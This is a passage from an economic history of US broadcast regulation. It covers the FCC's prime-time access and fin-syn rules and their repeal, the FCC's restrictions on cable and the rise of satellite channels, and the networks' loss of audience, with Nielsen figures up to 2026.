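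Affiliates made more money because all three in a city spent less on early-evening programmes at the same time, and their audiences fell by less than their costs. Competing stations could not legally have agreed to these cuts. The networks may have gained too, since they had fewer advertising minutes to sell and could charge more for each. Besen and colleagues conclude that the rule reduced competition, because viewers had no more channels to choose from at 7:30 p.m. than at 9:30 p.m. and lost the chance to see new network programmes at the earlier time.

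That verdict came in 1984 and may be too harsh on the rule's later effects. By 1994 producers were making popular new programmes for independent stations, which then relied less on reruns, and some affiliates were dropping network programmes in prime time to show the new ones. ABC told the FCC in 1995 that series such as *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* and *Hercules* had succeeded in prime time without relying on network affiliates. The access rule had guaranteed these producers customers for two decades, but no one has measured how much of their later success came from the rule and how much from the growing number of independent stations that needed programmes.

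The rule did not lead to a fourth network. A company that supplied only early-evening programmes could not spread its costs over a full schedule, and the 1952 channel plan left too few good stations for it to expand.

### New companies and new networks

The fin-syn rules forced the networks to give up their syndication businesses. CBS spun off its business as Viacom in 1971. In 1973, ABC sold its business to five of the division's executives, who later renamed it Worldvision, and NBC sold its own for $7.5 million. These businesses already existed inside the networks, so the rules changed who owned the reruns without adding any programmes or stations.

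Viacom nevertheless became a competitor. It bought the Paramount studio in 1994, and Paramount helped start a new broadcast network, UPN, the following year. The rules made Viacom independent, but they account for much less of what it did more than twenty years later, after it had grown through cable and acquisitions. In 1999 it agreed to merge with CBS, its former parent.

The same rules threatened new networks that grew large. In 1981 the Christian Broadcasting Network was about to reach 15 hours a week, the size at which fin-syn would apply. The FCC gave it a waiver after accepting that the rules would hold back its growth. Fox reached 15 hours of prime-time programmes a week shortly before revised rules took effect in 1991, then cut back to between 12 and 14. Complying would have disrupted the business of the Twentieth Century Fox studio, which belonged to the same company. Posner acknowledged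 that Fox might have been bluffing when it said the rules threatened its growth, but the cut in hours suggests that the limit mattered.

While Fox stayed below the limit, it had an advantage over its three larger competitors because it could make, own and syndicate its programmes and they could not. How much this helped Fox is unclear. In 1995 it made only 3.5 of its 15 hours of prime-time programmes and was producing shows for its competitors, including *Chicago Hope* for CBS. A rule that exempts small firms can help them enter a market, but it can also give them a reason to stop growing just below the limit.

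### Repeal and the mergers that followed

The FCC took 15 years to abandon the rules. The staff of its Network Inquiry recommended repeal in 1980. In 1983 the FCC tentatively agreed, finding that the networks no longer had significant market power, but pressure from Congress stopped it from acting. In 1990 Fox asked it to reopen the question. In 1991 the FCC adopted new rules over the dissent of two of its five commissioners, including the chairman.

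The 1991 rules let networks buy syndication rights from outside producers, but only in separate negotiations starting at least 30 days after the two sides agreed the licence fee. An independent syndicator still had to sell the reruns. The rules also barred a network from making more than 40 per cent of its prime-time entertainment itself, a limit the 1970 version did not have.

Besen and colleagues predicted in 1984 that if the FCC kept the rules, a court would eventually strike them down as arbitrary. The Seventh Circuit did so in November 1992 because the FCC had ignored the main objections, including the argument about risk and its own 1983 findings. The court did not hold that the FCC lacked the power to restrict networks.

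The FCC then dropped most of the rules in 1993 and set the rest to expire in November 1995, two years after a court lifted the consent decrees. The Seventh Circuit approved this schedule in 1994. Posner thought the remaining restrictions were out of date, but he conceded that the theory against them might be wrong and thought that this justified removing them gradually. The FCC ended them two months early, in September 1995, and the access rule expired in August 1996.

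Before the final repeal, the FCC looked for signs of harm and found little. The networks' own productions filled 20.2 per cent of their prime-time series hours in 1992–93, 19.0 per cent in 1993–94, 25.8 per cent in 1994–95 and 22.2 per cent in the autumn 1995 schedule. NBC reported that the networks had cancelled all the in-house series they launched in autumn 1994, which does not suggest favouritism. But two years was a short test, and the FCC had put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep the rules. The largest mergers, Disney's purchase of ABC and Westinghouse's purchase of CBS, had also been announced but not completed when the FCC made its decision.

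The defenders' best evidence came later, in *The Negative Effect of Concentration and Vertical Integration on Diversity and Quality*, by Mark Cooper, a fellow at a Fordham University research centre, and Derek Turner of the advocacy group Free Press. They examined about twenty years of television and film output up to the mid-2000s. They found that producers outside the major studios and networks supplied nearly half of prime-time programmes at the end of the 1980s but less than a fifth by the end of the period, and most of that was reality shows. In the meantime, each of the three original networks came under the same owner as a major studio. NBC was the last, after its parent General Electric agreed to buy Universal in 2003.

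The fin-syn rules probably kept networks and studios apart for two decades. Their repeal made these mergers worthwhile, since a network could now profit from reruns of its sister studio's programmes. But other changes in the law encouraged the mergers too. Cooper and Turner point out that the Cable Act of 1992 gave broadcasters more power to bargain for channels on cable systems, and that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the way for one company to own two stations in the largest cities. The repeal also cannot explain Westinghouse's purchase of CBS, since Westinghouse did not own a major studio.

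Cooper and Turner also report that networks often demanded part ownership of an independent producer's series before they would schedule it. The FCC had adopted the rules in 1970 to stop this practice. Besen and Krattenmaker's argument implies that such a demand only moves profit from one company to another. The practice matters to viewers if it drives out producers whose programmes were better or more varied, as Cooper and Turner believe it did.

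Posner doubted that more producers or owners meant more variety. He imagined a town with two channels where 90 per cent of viewers want comedy and 10 per cent want ballet. Two competing owners would both show comedy, because half of the comedy audience is 45 per cent of all viewers. A single owner of both channels would attract everyone by showing comedy on one and ballet on the other. But this example concerns who owns the channels, while Cooper and Turner's complaint is mainly about who makes the programmes. They measured quality partly by ratings and awards, and linked the loss of independent producers to falling network audiences. But the networks had already lost nearly a third of their prime-time share by 1992, before the repeal began.

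## How cable and satellite got round the limit on channels

By 1993, when the FCC began to drop the fin-syn rules, most American homes received television by cable, which the 1952 channel plan did not limit. Cable systems carried dozens of channels, many of which reached the local cable company by satellite. For much of the 1960s and 1970s, the FCC had tried to limit cable's growth in the large cities. Those restrictions ended between the mid-1970s and 1981, some because the FCC dropped them and others because a court struck them down.

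### Many channels on one wire

A shielded cable keeps most of its signal inside, unlike a broadcast, so a cable operator can use a wide range of frequencies and the operator in the next town can use the same ones. The number of channels therefore depends on the equipment rather than on a national table of channel assignments. By 1977, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on cable programmes in *Home Box Office, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, modern systems had room for 35 or more channels.

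Cable began in the 1940s as a way to improve television reception. An operator put up a tall aerial near a town with a poor signal, ran a wire to each house and charged a monthly fee. Some operators then added broadcasts from stations in other cities, known as distant signals. They relayed these over chains of microwave towers, so the cost rose with distance.

Satellites removed that cost. A communications satellite circles the earth once a day above the equator, so it stays over the same spot. A programme company sends its signal up once, and the satellite sends it back down over the whole country. Any cable system with a suitable dish can receive the signal, whether the system is 50 miles away or 2,000, and each extra system adds only the cost of its dish. If a company pays an illustrative $1.5 million a year for a satellite channel, it spends $15 a year per subscriber with 100,000 subscribers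 and 15 cents with 10 million.

A satellite channel had the same economies of scale as a broadcast network, but it needed only cable companies willing to carry it, rather than affiliates with good licences in almost every large city.

### Protecting local stations

The FCC at first declined to regulate cable, saying it had no legal authority to do so. Broadcasters began to press for rules once cable operators moved into cities that already had decent reception. According to Hazlett's *CATV* (1991), the FCC wanted stations to perform costly public duties such as local programming, and it protected their profits so they could afford to. The FCC worried most about the struggling UHF stations.

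In 1962 the FCC refused a company permission to build microwave relays for a cable system, because the system would have hurt a local station. In 1965 it issued rules for cable systems that used microwave, and in 1966 it extended them to all cable systems. One of the 1965 rules let a network affiliate demand that a cable system black out a distant station's showing of a network programme within 15 days before or after the affiliate's own broadcast of it, according to *Kiro Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission*, a later case about such blackouts.

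The 1966 rules were much stricter in the 100 largest television markets, which had 86 per cent of television households in the late 1970s. A cable operator there could bring in a distant signal only after proving at a hearing that this would serve the public and not harm UHF stations. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's authority in 1968, in a case about bringing distant stations into San Diego. Later that year the FCC suspended the hearings and instead required operators to get the distant station's consent, which almost every station refused. The industry called this period "the freeze", according to the Second Circuit's decision in *Malrite T.V. of New York v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981).

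New rules in 1972 replaced the freeze with a quota. Cable systems had to carry all local stations and could add distant ones up to a total that depended on market size.

| Market | Network stations | Independent stations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 largest | 3 | 3 |
| Next 50 | 3 | 2 |
| Smaller | 3 | 1 |

A system in a top-50 city with three affiliates and one independent could therefore import two more independents. In the 100 largest markets, a system whose local stations already filled the quota could still add two. Systems more than 35 miles from any city with a station faced no limit.

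Under the rules, a local station that had bought exclusive rights to a syndicated programme could also make the cable system delete it from distant signals. In the 50 largest markets the station could demand this even if it had no plans to show the programme at that time. "Leapfrogging" rules generally made operators choose nearer stations over more distant ones.

This package came from an agreement among broadcasters, cable operators and programme owners, which the White House and the FCC's chairman, Dean Burch, helped negotiate. In a statement attached to the FCC's *Cable Television Report and Order* (1972), Burch said the FCC had set the number of signals at the minimum that would give adequate service and "get cable moving". He pointed out that 11 of the 50 largest markets had no independent station and another 17 had only one, so a few imported signals would be worth paying for there.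 Commissioner Nicholas Johnson wanted almost no limit on imported signals and thought the rules would help cable only in some of the smallest markets. Both expected cable to struggle in the very largest cities, and Burch thought that in New York and Los Angeles, where viewers already had many stations, it would have to sell new services of its own.

### The copyright problem

Broadcasters lost viewers to cable, but their stronger complaint was that cable operators sold subscribers programmes without having paid for them. The networks and stations spent about $2.9 billion on producing and buying programmes in 1977. The Supreme Court ruled in 1968, and again in 1974, that this use of their programmes did not infringe copyright, because a cable system did what a viewer did with an aerial. In a passage quoted by the National Law Journal, the Court in 1974 called relaying a station's signal "essentially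 a viewer function", however far away the station was. Cable operators, like fast followers in AI, therefore needed no permission.

The FCC's limits on distant signals were a crude substitute for copyright. They restricted how much programming cable systems could take from distant stations, but did not make the systems pay for it. Congress could have settled the matter, but for years the cable, broadcasting and programme industries could each block a bill they disliked.

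The Copyright Act of 1976 created a compulsory licence that let cable operators carry any broadcast signal the FCC permitted without asking the programmes' owners. In return, each operator paid a statutory royalty based on its revenue and the number of distant signals it carried. A new body, the Copyright Royalty Tribunal, collected and distributed the money. Congress chose this over ordinary copyright because it thought it impractical for cable operators to negotiate with the owner of every programme they carried. The stations' refusals during the freeze suggest that many owners would not have agreed anyway.

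The compulsory licence removed the main remaining argument for the FCC's limits. After a long inquiry, the FCC voted in 1980 to abolish both the quota and the syndicated exclusivity rules. Three commissioners dissented at least in part. One of them, James Quello, had supported earlier steps to free cable, including the end of the leapfrogging rules, but his *Dissenting Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello* (Quello, 1980) called the loss of exclusivity inequitable and unnecessary. The Commerce Department had proposed requiring new and expanding cable systems to get a station's consent before carrying its programmes, but the FCC rejected this as contrary to the new copyright law.

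Broadcasters, programme suppliers and sports leagues sued, and the Second Circuit suspended the repeal until it ruled for the FCC in June 1981. The limits therefore lasted about a year after the FCC voted to repeal them. The court held that the FCC had studied the evidence and that the choice belonged to the agency. It did not decide whether repeal was the best policy.

### Films, sport and the fear of siphoning

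The FCC had separate rules for programmes that viewers paid for by the channel or by the show. It wrote them in 1968 for subscription broadcasting, in which an ordinary station scrambled its signal and charged viewers to unscramble it. In 1969 it decided not to apply them to cable, because it had no evidence that pay cable could harm free television. Nine months later it reversed that decision. Becker (1978), in *Unleashing Cable T.V., Leashing the FCC*, notes that the FCC had no new data and covered the change in a single paragraph of an order mainly about something else.

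Under the 1975 version of the rules, a pay channel generally could not show a film between three and ten years old, with exceptions such as foreign-language films and films that a local station had contracted to show. It could not show a major sporting event live if free television in that market had carried it live in any of the previous five seasons. It could not run advertisements, and films and sport together could fill no more than 90 per cent of its hours.

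The FCC feared "siphoning", in which pay channels would outbid free television for the best programmes. One commissioner estimated that subscribers would pay 15 to 30 cents an hour to see a recent film, while advertisers paid about 3 cents a viewer. At those prices, a million subscribers would bring in as much money as 5 to 10 million viewers of free television, so a small group of paying homes could take a film away from a much larger audience.

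The arithmetic is sound as far as it goes, but the FCC had not shown that siphoning would happen. A film's owner could sell it to a pay channel first and to a network later, as studios already did with cinemas and television. In March 1977 the D.C. Circuit struck down the cable rules on three grounds:

- Congress had given the FCC no express power over cable, and preventing this kind of competition was not a well-established aim of its broadcasting rules.
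- The FCC had no evidence of the harm it wanted to prevent.
- The rules restricted speech, and the usual excuse for doing so in broadcasting, that stations would otherwise drown each other out, did not apply to a cable.

The judges also criticised the many private conversations that commissioners and staff had held with interested companies while writing the rules. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

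### HBO and Ted Turner's Atlanta station

In 1972 the FCC opened the domestic satellite business to any company with the money and technical skill to enter it, instead of reserving it for one company. The policy became known as "open skies". Western Union launched the first American domestic communications satellite in 1974, and the electronics company RCA followed in 1975.

Home Box Office (HBO), a pay channel owned by the publisher Time Inc., began in 1972 by sending films and sport to cable systems in the north-east over microwave links. On 30 September 1975 it used a satellite to bring the Manila boxing match between Muhammad Ali and Joe Frazier to cable subscribers in Florida and Mississippi. From then on it could sell the same service to cable systems anywhere in the country. Systems that bought it typically charged $5 to $7 a month on top of a basic fee of $5 or $6.

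HBO did this while the FCC's film and sport rules were still in force. The rules limited what it could offer, but they allowed films less than three years old, which were its main attraction, and did not keep it from starting.

Ted Turner owned a small independent UHF station in Atlanta that showed old films, reruns and baseball. In December 1976 a separate company began sending the station's signal to cable systems by satellite. The cable systems paid that company a small fee per subscriber, and Turner earned money by selling advertisers a larger audience. Cable subscribers hundreds of miles away saw the station as clearly as any network affiliate, while local viewers without cable still had the usual disadvantages of UHF. The station, later called WTBS, became a "superstation", the industry's term for an independent station with a national cable audience.

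Turner depended on the FCC more than HBO did. His station was a distant signal, so a cable system subject to the quota had to use one of its places to carry it. The leapfrogging rules would have stopped many systems from choosing an Atlanta station over nearer ones, but the FCC had dropped those rules shortly before he began. The compulsory licence then prevented programme owners from forbidding cable systems to carry his station. When the quota ended, systems could add it without giving up another.

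The FCC at first required cable systems to receive satellite channels with dishes about nine metres across, which cost far more than most small systems could spend on one channel. In late 1976 it accepted dishes half that width. This decision drew less attention than the court cases, but it lowered the cost for every system that wanted satellite channels.

### How fast cable spread

*Broadcast Television*, an FCC staff paper (Levy, Ford-Livene and Levine, 2002), gives the share of television homes that subscribed to cable and the share that could subscribe because a cable ran past them.

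| Year | Homes with cable | Homes a cable passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 14.1 per cent | 33.2 per cent (1976) |
| 1980 | 24.0 per cent | 43.7 per cent |
| 1985 | 42.7 per cent | 75.3 per cent |
| 1990 | 55.5 per cent | 92.4 per cent |

Of the homes that could get cable, 55 per cent subscribed in 1980 and 60 per cent in 1990 (the second column divided by the third). Most of the growth in that decade therefore came from laying cable past more homes, mainly in places the companies had not previously served, including the big cities.

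The share of subscribers whose cable system had 30 or more channels also rose, from 8.6 per cent in 1980 to 92.2 per cent in 1991, according to Levy (1991), in *Competition and Regulation in Cable TV*. Over the same years the number of national cable networks rose from 27 to 72. They included the news channel CNN, the sports channel ESPN and the music channel MTV. Levy credits satellites with much of this expansion.

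Most cable networks earned money from advertisers and from a fee that cable companies paid for each subscriber. A network aimed at children or at people who liked one kind of music could survive on a small audience if cable companies thought it helped to sell subscriptions. A fourth broadcast network could not survive on such a small audience because it relied on advertising alone.

### What people in cable homes watched

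Before the FCC lifted its limits, it wanted to know how many viewers local stations would lose. Rolla Edward Park, who had also modelled a fourth network, estimated the loss in *Audience Diversion Due to Cable Television* (1980). Earlier studies had used figures for whole markets, which mixed homes with and without cable. Park used viewing diaries from 121 counties, each with a single cable system, so he knew which channels the cable homes in each county could receive.

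Park assumed that viewers divide their time among stations in proportion to how attractive each type of station is:

share of station i = aᵢ ÷ (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

He set the attractiveness of a local VHF affiliate at 1 and estimated the values for other stations from the diaries. A distant VHF independent on cable scored 0.40. A distant VHF affiliate scored 0.38, or half that if the cable system had to black out duplicate programmes. Cable also made local UHF stations about 37 per cent more attractive.

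If a city's only stations are three VHF affiliates, a cable system might add three distant independents, each drawing 40 per cent as much viewing as an affiliate. In cable homes, the local stations would then have 3 ÷ (3 + 3 × 0.40), or about 71 per cent of viewing, a loss of 29 per cent. If 30 per cent of homes have cable, the stations lose less than 9 per cent of their total audience.

Park projected that in markets with three local affiliates, stations would soon lose 6 per cent or less under the existing rules and 11 per cent or less without them. In the long run, as more homes subscribed, the loss could reach 25 per cent, and more in towns with only one or two stations. UHF stations would lose less than VHF stations and might even gain. Park concluded that broadcasting "will continue to prosper". The FCC relied on this work when it predicted that unregulated cable would take less than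 10 per cent of local stations' audiences.

Park acknowledged that his model left out pay television and other new services, which turned out to be a serious omission. Wirth and Bloch's *The Broadcasters* gives figures from the ratings company Nielsen for the three networks' combined share of prime-time viewing in different kinds of home.

| Season | No cable | Basic cable | Pay cable |
|---|---|---|---|
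| 1979–80 | 87.0 per cent | 80.5 per cent | 64.5 per cent |
| 1980–81 | 86.0 per cent | 78.8 per cent | 63.3 per cent |
| 1981–82 | 84.5 per cent | 75.3 per cent | 59.3 per cent |

In 1979–80 the networks' share was 6.5 points lower in homes with basic cable than in homes without cable, and 22.5 points lower in homes that also paid for a channel such as HBO. Cable may not have caused the whole difference, because people who pay extra for films probably watched fewer network programmes to begin with. But over the next two seasons the networks lost about five points in each kind of cable home and only 2.5 points in homes without cable, which is hard to explain by taste alone.

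Local stations lost viewers in a similar way. In the 50 largest markets in 1981–82, they had 94.7 per cent of all-day viewing in homes without cable and 73.8 per cent in homes with it, or about 22 per cent less. The difference was larger in smaller markets. If 30 per cent of homes in a large market had cable, a 22 per cent loss in those homes would reduce the stations' total audience by about 7 per cent, which was within the FCC's forecast. If 55.5 per cent had cable, as homes nationally did in 1990, the same difference would reduce it by 12 per cent. The FCC's forecast was reasonable for the cable service and number of subscribers of 1980, but both soon changed.

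The forecasters were more accurate about money. Wirth and Bloch compared what 105 CBS affiliates charged for their most expensive 30-second advertisement with the audience for *M\*A\*S\*H*, the most popular half-hour programme on the average CBS affiliate in November 1982. A station with a 10 per cent smaller share of local households charged only about 1 to 2.5 per cent less. Prices were higher in cities where a few stations had most of the viewers, as measured by the HHI. Wirth and Bloch concluded that advertisers paid for access to a local mass audience that only a few stations could provide. Cable systems took viewers but sold little advertising, so they were not an alternative for advertisers.

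This compared different cities at one moment, so it cannot show what happens to a station that loses viewers year after year. Cable networks also became serious competitors for advertising, with revenue rising from $45 million in 1980 to $1.4 billion in 1990. But Levy and colleagues found that in the 1990s broadcasters' share of television advertising fell much less than their share of viewing.

### How much the rules delayed cable

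The rules almost certainly slowed cable in the cities. The Second Circuit thought they were a large part of why cable entered the 1970s as a small industry in rural areas and small towns. In 1979 only about a third of television households could get cable, and most of those households were outside the major metropolitan areas. Studies the FCC considered found that carrying four distant independent stations raised the share of homes that subscribed by at least nine percentage points on average. In a city where cable passed 500,000 homes, that is at least 45,000 more subscribers. According to Hazlett, the FCC made it largely uneconomic for cable companies to enter the large markets, though it did not forbid them to.

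It is less clear how much sooner cable would have grown without the rules. Subscribers rose from 1.2 million in 1965 to 3.9 million in 1970, the strictest years of FCC control, because small towns with poor reception still wanted cable. In the largest cities, distant signals were worth less because viewers already had many stations. Expansion was also expensive. The D.C. Circuit cited an estimate that extending cable would cost some $8 billion for the urban areas that still lacked it and perhaps $240 billion for the rural half of the population.

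Without the federal restrictions, cable would probably have reached many middle-sized cities several years earlier with a few imported stations. But it could not have offered dozens of national channels much before the late 1970s, mainly because the United States had no domestic satellite to carry them cheaply until 1974.

The order of events supports this. Between 1975 and 1980, before the FCC had lifted the quota on distant signals, the share of homes with cable rose from 14.1 to 24.0 per cent and pay subscriptions rose from about 305,000 to 7.4 million. The repeal came too late to explain this growth, so HBO's satellite feed and the channels that copied it are the more likely cause. The repeal may have contributed to the rapid wiring of cities after 1981, but so did better programmes and, from 1984, a federal law that freed most systems from local price control. Nobody has separated these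 effects.

If the FCC had tried to stop cable for good, its film and sport rules would not have survived in court for long, but its quota on distant signals might have. The Supreme Court had accepted the FCC's power to limit distant signals, and in 1981 the Second Circuit deferred to the agency so readily that it might also have let the FCC keep the limits. However, another court had already ordered the FCC in 1979 to reconsider whether it still needed the exclusivity rules after the Copyright Act.

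Subscription broadcasting shows how strict rules could hold back a weaker rival. The D.C. Circuit left similar film and sport limits in place for subscription stations, few if any of which had opened since the FCC authorised them in 1968. Some of the companies in the case blamed the rules, and the FCC did not rebut this. Each subscription station had only one channel and nothing to sell but the programmes the rules restricted. Cable could survive the same rules because it also sold better reception and local stations.

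A quota on distant signals also did not cover channels made for cable. To keep cable small, the FCC would have had to restrict these channels too, but it was encouraging them. It had required large cable systems to produce their own programmes, a rule the Supreme Court upheld in 1972. The FCC's decisions on satellites mattered at least as much as its repeals. If it had given one company control of domestic satellites or kept requiring large dishes, new channels would have paid more to reach each cable system, and probably fewer would have started.

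Hazlett points out that the scarcity of broadcast stations eventually helped cable, because the FCC had licensed so few that viewers in most cities had little choice and would pay for more. But local governments usually protected the existing cable operator from competition. By 1988 rival cable companies competed for the same homes in only about 50 places, when the country had some 9,900 cable systems. A new channel no longer needed a VHF station in every large city, but to reach a town's cable viewers it usually needed the consent of a single company.

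## How far the networks fell, and which causes account for it

ABC, CBS and NBC lost about a third of their prime-time audience share between 1980 and the early 1990s, while cable systems were adding many satellite channels. In the same years, hundreds of new UHF stations also opened, Fox started a fourth network, and most households bought a videocassette recorder (VCR).

### The audience figures

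The three networks drew 90 per cent of the prime-time audience in 1970, according to the Seventh Circuit, and almost 90 per cent in 1979–80. *The End of the Networks* (Morris 2007) dates the peak, at over 90 per cent, to 1977. The share then fell by more than two points a year. *Decline of the Big Three Networks* (Markert 2023) puts it at 61 per cent in 1990–91. The Seventh Circuit put it at 62 per cent in 1992, and the one-point difference could come from the method of counting.

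The largest audiences also shrank. The last episode of *M\*A\*S\*H* drew 60.2 per cent of television homes in 1983, and the last episode of *Friends* drew 29.8 per cent in 2004, according to the media scholar William Kunz in *FCC Studies of the Television Marketplace under George W. Bush*.

Levy and colleagues used Nielsen data to divide prime-time viewing among types of channel.

| Season | Network affiliates | Independent stations | Basic cable | Pay cable | Public television and other |
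|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–85 | 69.2 | 15.0 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| 1989–90 | 57.3 | 19.1 | 14.5 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 1994–95 | 58.4 | 9.7 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 2000–01 | 49.6 | 3.5 | 36.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

(Per cent of viewing. The figures are scaled to add up to 100 because many homes had more than one set on, which makes them slightly lower than other published shares.)

The combined share of affiliates and independents fell steadily, from 84 per cent in 1984–85 to 53 per cent in 2000–01. The affiliates' share alone seems to level off after 1990, but only because Fox's stations move into that column by 1994–95 and those of three smaller new networks by 2000–01.

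The latest figures come from The Gauge, Nielsen's monthly report on how Americans use their television sets. In July 2026 streaming had 49.0 per cent of viewing time, broadcast 19.5 per cent and cable 18.7 per cent (Nielsen, *TV Usage Kicks Usual Summer Slowdown, Fueled by World Cup and Streaming*, 2026). In August, after the football World Cup had ended, streaming had 49.6 per cent, cable 18.9 per cent and broadcast 17.5 per cent (Rijo, *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge*, 2026). The other 14.0 per cent was mostly gaming and viewing that Nielsen could not identify. Streaming first passed broadcast and cable combined in May 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

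The Gauge covers the whole day and every broadcast station, so its figures do not continue the series that runs from 90 to 62 per cent. Levy and colleagues' all-day figures are a better match, with broadcast stations of all kinds falling from 86.6 per cent of viewing in 1984–85 to 50.3 per cent in 2000–01. Broadcasting's share in The Gauge for August 2026 was about 20 per cent (17.5 ÷ 86.0), leaving out the 14.0 per cent that belongs to no channel or service.

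Even this comparison is rough. The Gauge leaves out phones and computers, and Nielsen plans to change its method from the September 2026 edition. A column in the trade publication MediaPost, *Why Nielsen Keeps Publishing 'The Gouge'* (2026), accused the company of knowingly overstating streaming's lead. Broadcasting's share is also higher when only services that carry advertising are counted, at 26.6 per cent of viewing in the second quarter of 2026 (Manfredi, 2026, *NBA Playoffs, World Cup Stabilize Ad-Supported Broadcast TV Viewership in Q2*). But none of these problems is large enough to cast doubt on a fall from seven-eighths of viewing to about a fifth.

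### What the dates can show

| Period | Rules and technology | Three networks' prime-time share |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–75 | FCC adopts the fin-syn rules, the access rule and the cable quota, and opens the satellite business | 90 per cent (1970) |
| 1975–80 | HBO moves to satellite, the FCC allows smaller dishes, a court strikes down the film and sport limits | Over 90 per cent (1977), almost 90 per cent (1979–80) |
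| 1980–85 | The cable quota ends, and cable passes three-quarters of homes | 69 per cent (1984–85, scaled) |
| 1985–92 | Fox starts, and VCRs reach about 70 per cent of homes | 61 per cent (1990–91), 62 per cent (1992) |
| 1993–96 | The fin-syn rules, consent decrees and access rule end | No recovery |

The timing is evidence against the programme rules as a direct cause, because the networks lost almost no viewers in their first decade under the rules. Cable fits the timing much better. HBO's satellite feed had little effect on the national audience figures at first, because most homes did not yet have cable, but the networks' share dropped as cable reached the cities.

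Timing cannot separate the effects of causes that grew together. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of homes with cable more than doubled, the share with a VCR rose from 1 to 66 per cent, and the number of commercial UHF stations rose from 218 to 545. A rule can also have delayed effects. The access rule, for example, might have helped independent stations survive the 1970s and take viewers from the networks in the 1980s.

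Comparing homes with and without cable helps. In cable homes, the three networks' affiliates had 52.8 per cent of all-day viewing in 1984–85 and 43.0 per cent in 1989–90. In homes without cable their share slipped only from 74.3 to 70.7 per cent. Meanwhile the proportion of homes with cable rose from 42.7 to 55.5 per cent. If every home watched the same amount of television, the networks' loss divides roughly as follows:

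- Homes that took up cable cost the networks about 2.8 points (12.8 per cent of homes × the 21.5-point gap between the two groups in 1984–85).
- Falling network viewing in cable homes cost about 5.4 points (55.5 per cent of homes × 9.8).
- Falling network viewing in homes without cable cost about 1.6 points (44.5 per cent of homes × 3.6).

By this estimate, cable homes account for about five-sixths of the loss. The sum, 9.8 points, is a little below the actual fall of 11.1 because cable homes watch more television than other homes.

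In 1990–91 cable homes watched 31.9 hours of broadcast television a week and homes without cable watched 41.6. Part of this gap of almost ten hours may again reflect taste, but cable homes also watched more television overall, and Levy and colleagues think that without cable they would probably have watched more broadcasting than other homes did. If Levy and colleagues are right, the true effect of cable was larger than the gap. By 2000–01 the gap was more than 18 hours.

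### Fox as a test case

DuMont closed its network in 1955, and the United Network failed in 1967. Fox, which started in 1986, was the first new network to last, so its advantages over those two help explain what had kept others out.

In 1985 and 1986, Rupert Murdoch, an Australian-born newspaper publisher, bought the Twentieth Century Fox film studio and television stations in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Washington, Dallas and Houston. His Fox network began with original prime-time programmes on Sundays only and gradually expanded to five nights a week by 1990. This let it build an audience before it had to pay for a full schedule.

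The studio gave Fox a library of old films and series, income from reruns, and people who knew how to make programmes, but in 1995 Fox made less than a quarter of its own prime-time hours. Owning a studio also did not guarantee a large audience. Two other studio owners, Warner Brothers and Paramount's parent Viacom, followed with the WB and UPN networks. In 1999–2000 each network reached under 3 million homes in prime time, compared with an average of 8.2 million for the four large networks. The WB and UPN merged in 2006.

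Stations mattered more. Most of Fox's affiliates were on UHF, and Morris calls cable "the great equalizer" that let the network succeed. In 1980 a fourth network could have reached at most 63.6 per cent of homes. By 1990 there were two and a half times as many commercial UHF stations, and over half of homes had cable. About 380 commercial stations had no network, so Fox had plenty to recruit.

The higher limit on station ownership probably mattered less than people often assume. Until the mid-1980s a company could own seven television stations, at most five of them VHF. Murdoch's original six stations, three VHF and three UHF, would have been legal under that limit. In 1985 the limit rose to twelve, as long as the stations reached at most 25 per cent of television homes, with UHF stations counted at half their reach. This gave Fox room to buy more. Congress raised the cap to 35 per cent of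 homes in 1996, ten years after Fox began. Kunz reports that two lobbyists for Fox's parent company devised a clause in the same law that made the FCC review its ownership rules every two years. By then Fox had joined the established broadcasters in wanting those rules loosened.

Fox's exemption from the fin-syn rules also helped it. In 1991 the FCC considered applying the rules to any company that supplied 11 hours of prime-time programmes a week, when Fox was already supplying 12. It set the threshold at 15 hours instead, and Fox stayed below it. But after the rules ended, Fox still did not expand to the 22 hours its competitors filled, so the threshold cannot be the main reason it kept a shorter schedule.

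Fox was not the main cause of the three networks' losses. It began in 1986, after the networks had already lost much of their share. In Levy and colleagues' table, the networks' affiliates lost 11.9 points of prime-time share between 1984–85 and 1989–90, while basic cable gained 8.0 and independents, including Fox's stations, gained 4.1. Even if Fox had taken all of the independents' gain, it would account for only about a third of the affiliates' loss over those five years.

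### Viewers left faster than advertisers

In 1991 two FCC economists, Florence Setzer and Jonathan Levy, concluded that broadcasting had suffered "an irreversible long-term decline in audience and revenue share". They thought some stations might close. In 2002 Levy and two colleagues found that the prediction about shares had been right but the damage was smaller than expected. No full-power station had shut down, and the number on the air had grown from 1,442 in 1990 to 1,619 in 2000. Advertising revenue had risen even after inflation.

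| | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast advertising (billions of 1982–84 dollars) | 13.9 | 20.4 | 26.0 |
| Of which, sold by networks | 6.2 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Broadcasters' share of television advertising | 99.4 per cent | 91.0 per cent | 74.4 per cent |

Revenue fell sharply in 2001, a recession year without the elections and Olympics of 2000, but it was still higher than in 1990.

Advertisers paid more to reach a viewer on broadcast television than on cable. In 2001 broadcasters had 53.7 per cent of viewing on channels with advertising and 71.5 per cent of the advertising money, and cable had the rest of both. Broadcasters therefore earned about 2.2 times as much as cable for each point of viewing, down from about 2.8 times in 1990.

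Advertisers paid this premium because a single network still reached far more people than any cable channel. In 1990 the average large network drew about nine times as many prime-time homes as the average of the four largest cable channels, and in 2000 it drew 5.6 times as many. An advertiser could assemble an equally large audience from many cable channels, but it would have to make more deals and reach some viewers several times.

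Networks also raised prices and sold more time. The following rough calculation covers one of the four largest networks over the 1990s:

change in revenue = change in audience × change in advertising minutes × change in price

The average prime-time audience fell by 23 per cent, while advertising minutes rose by 16 per cent and the price of reaching a thousand homes rose by 38 per cent. Together, these changes imply that revenue rose by about 23 per cent (0.77 × 1.16 × 1.38 ≈ 1.23). Consumer prices rose by 32 per cent, so a large network's prime-time revenue probably fell slightly in real terms. If so, the growth in total network revenue came mostly from newer networks and other times of day.

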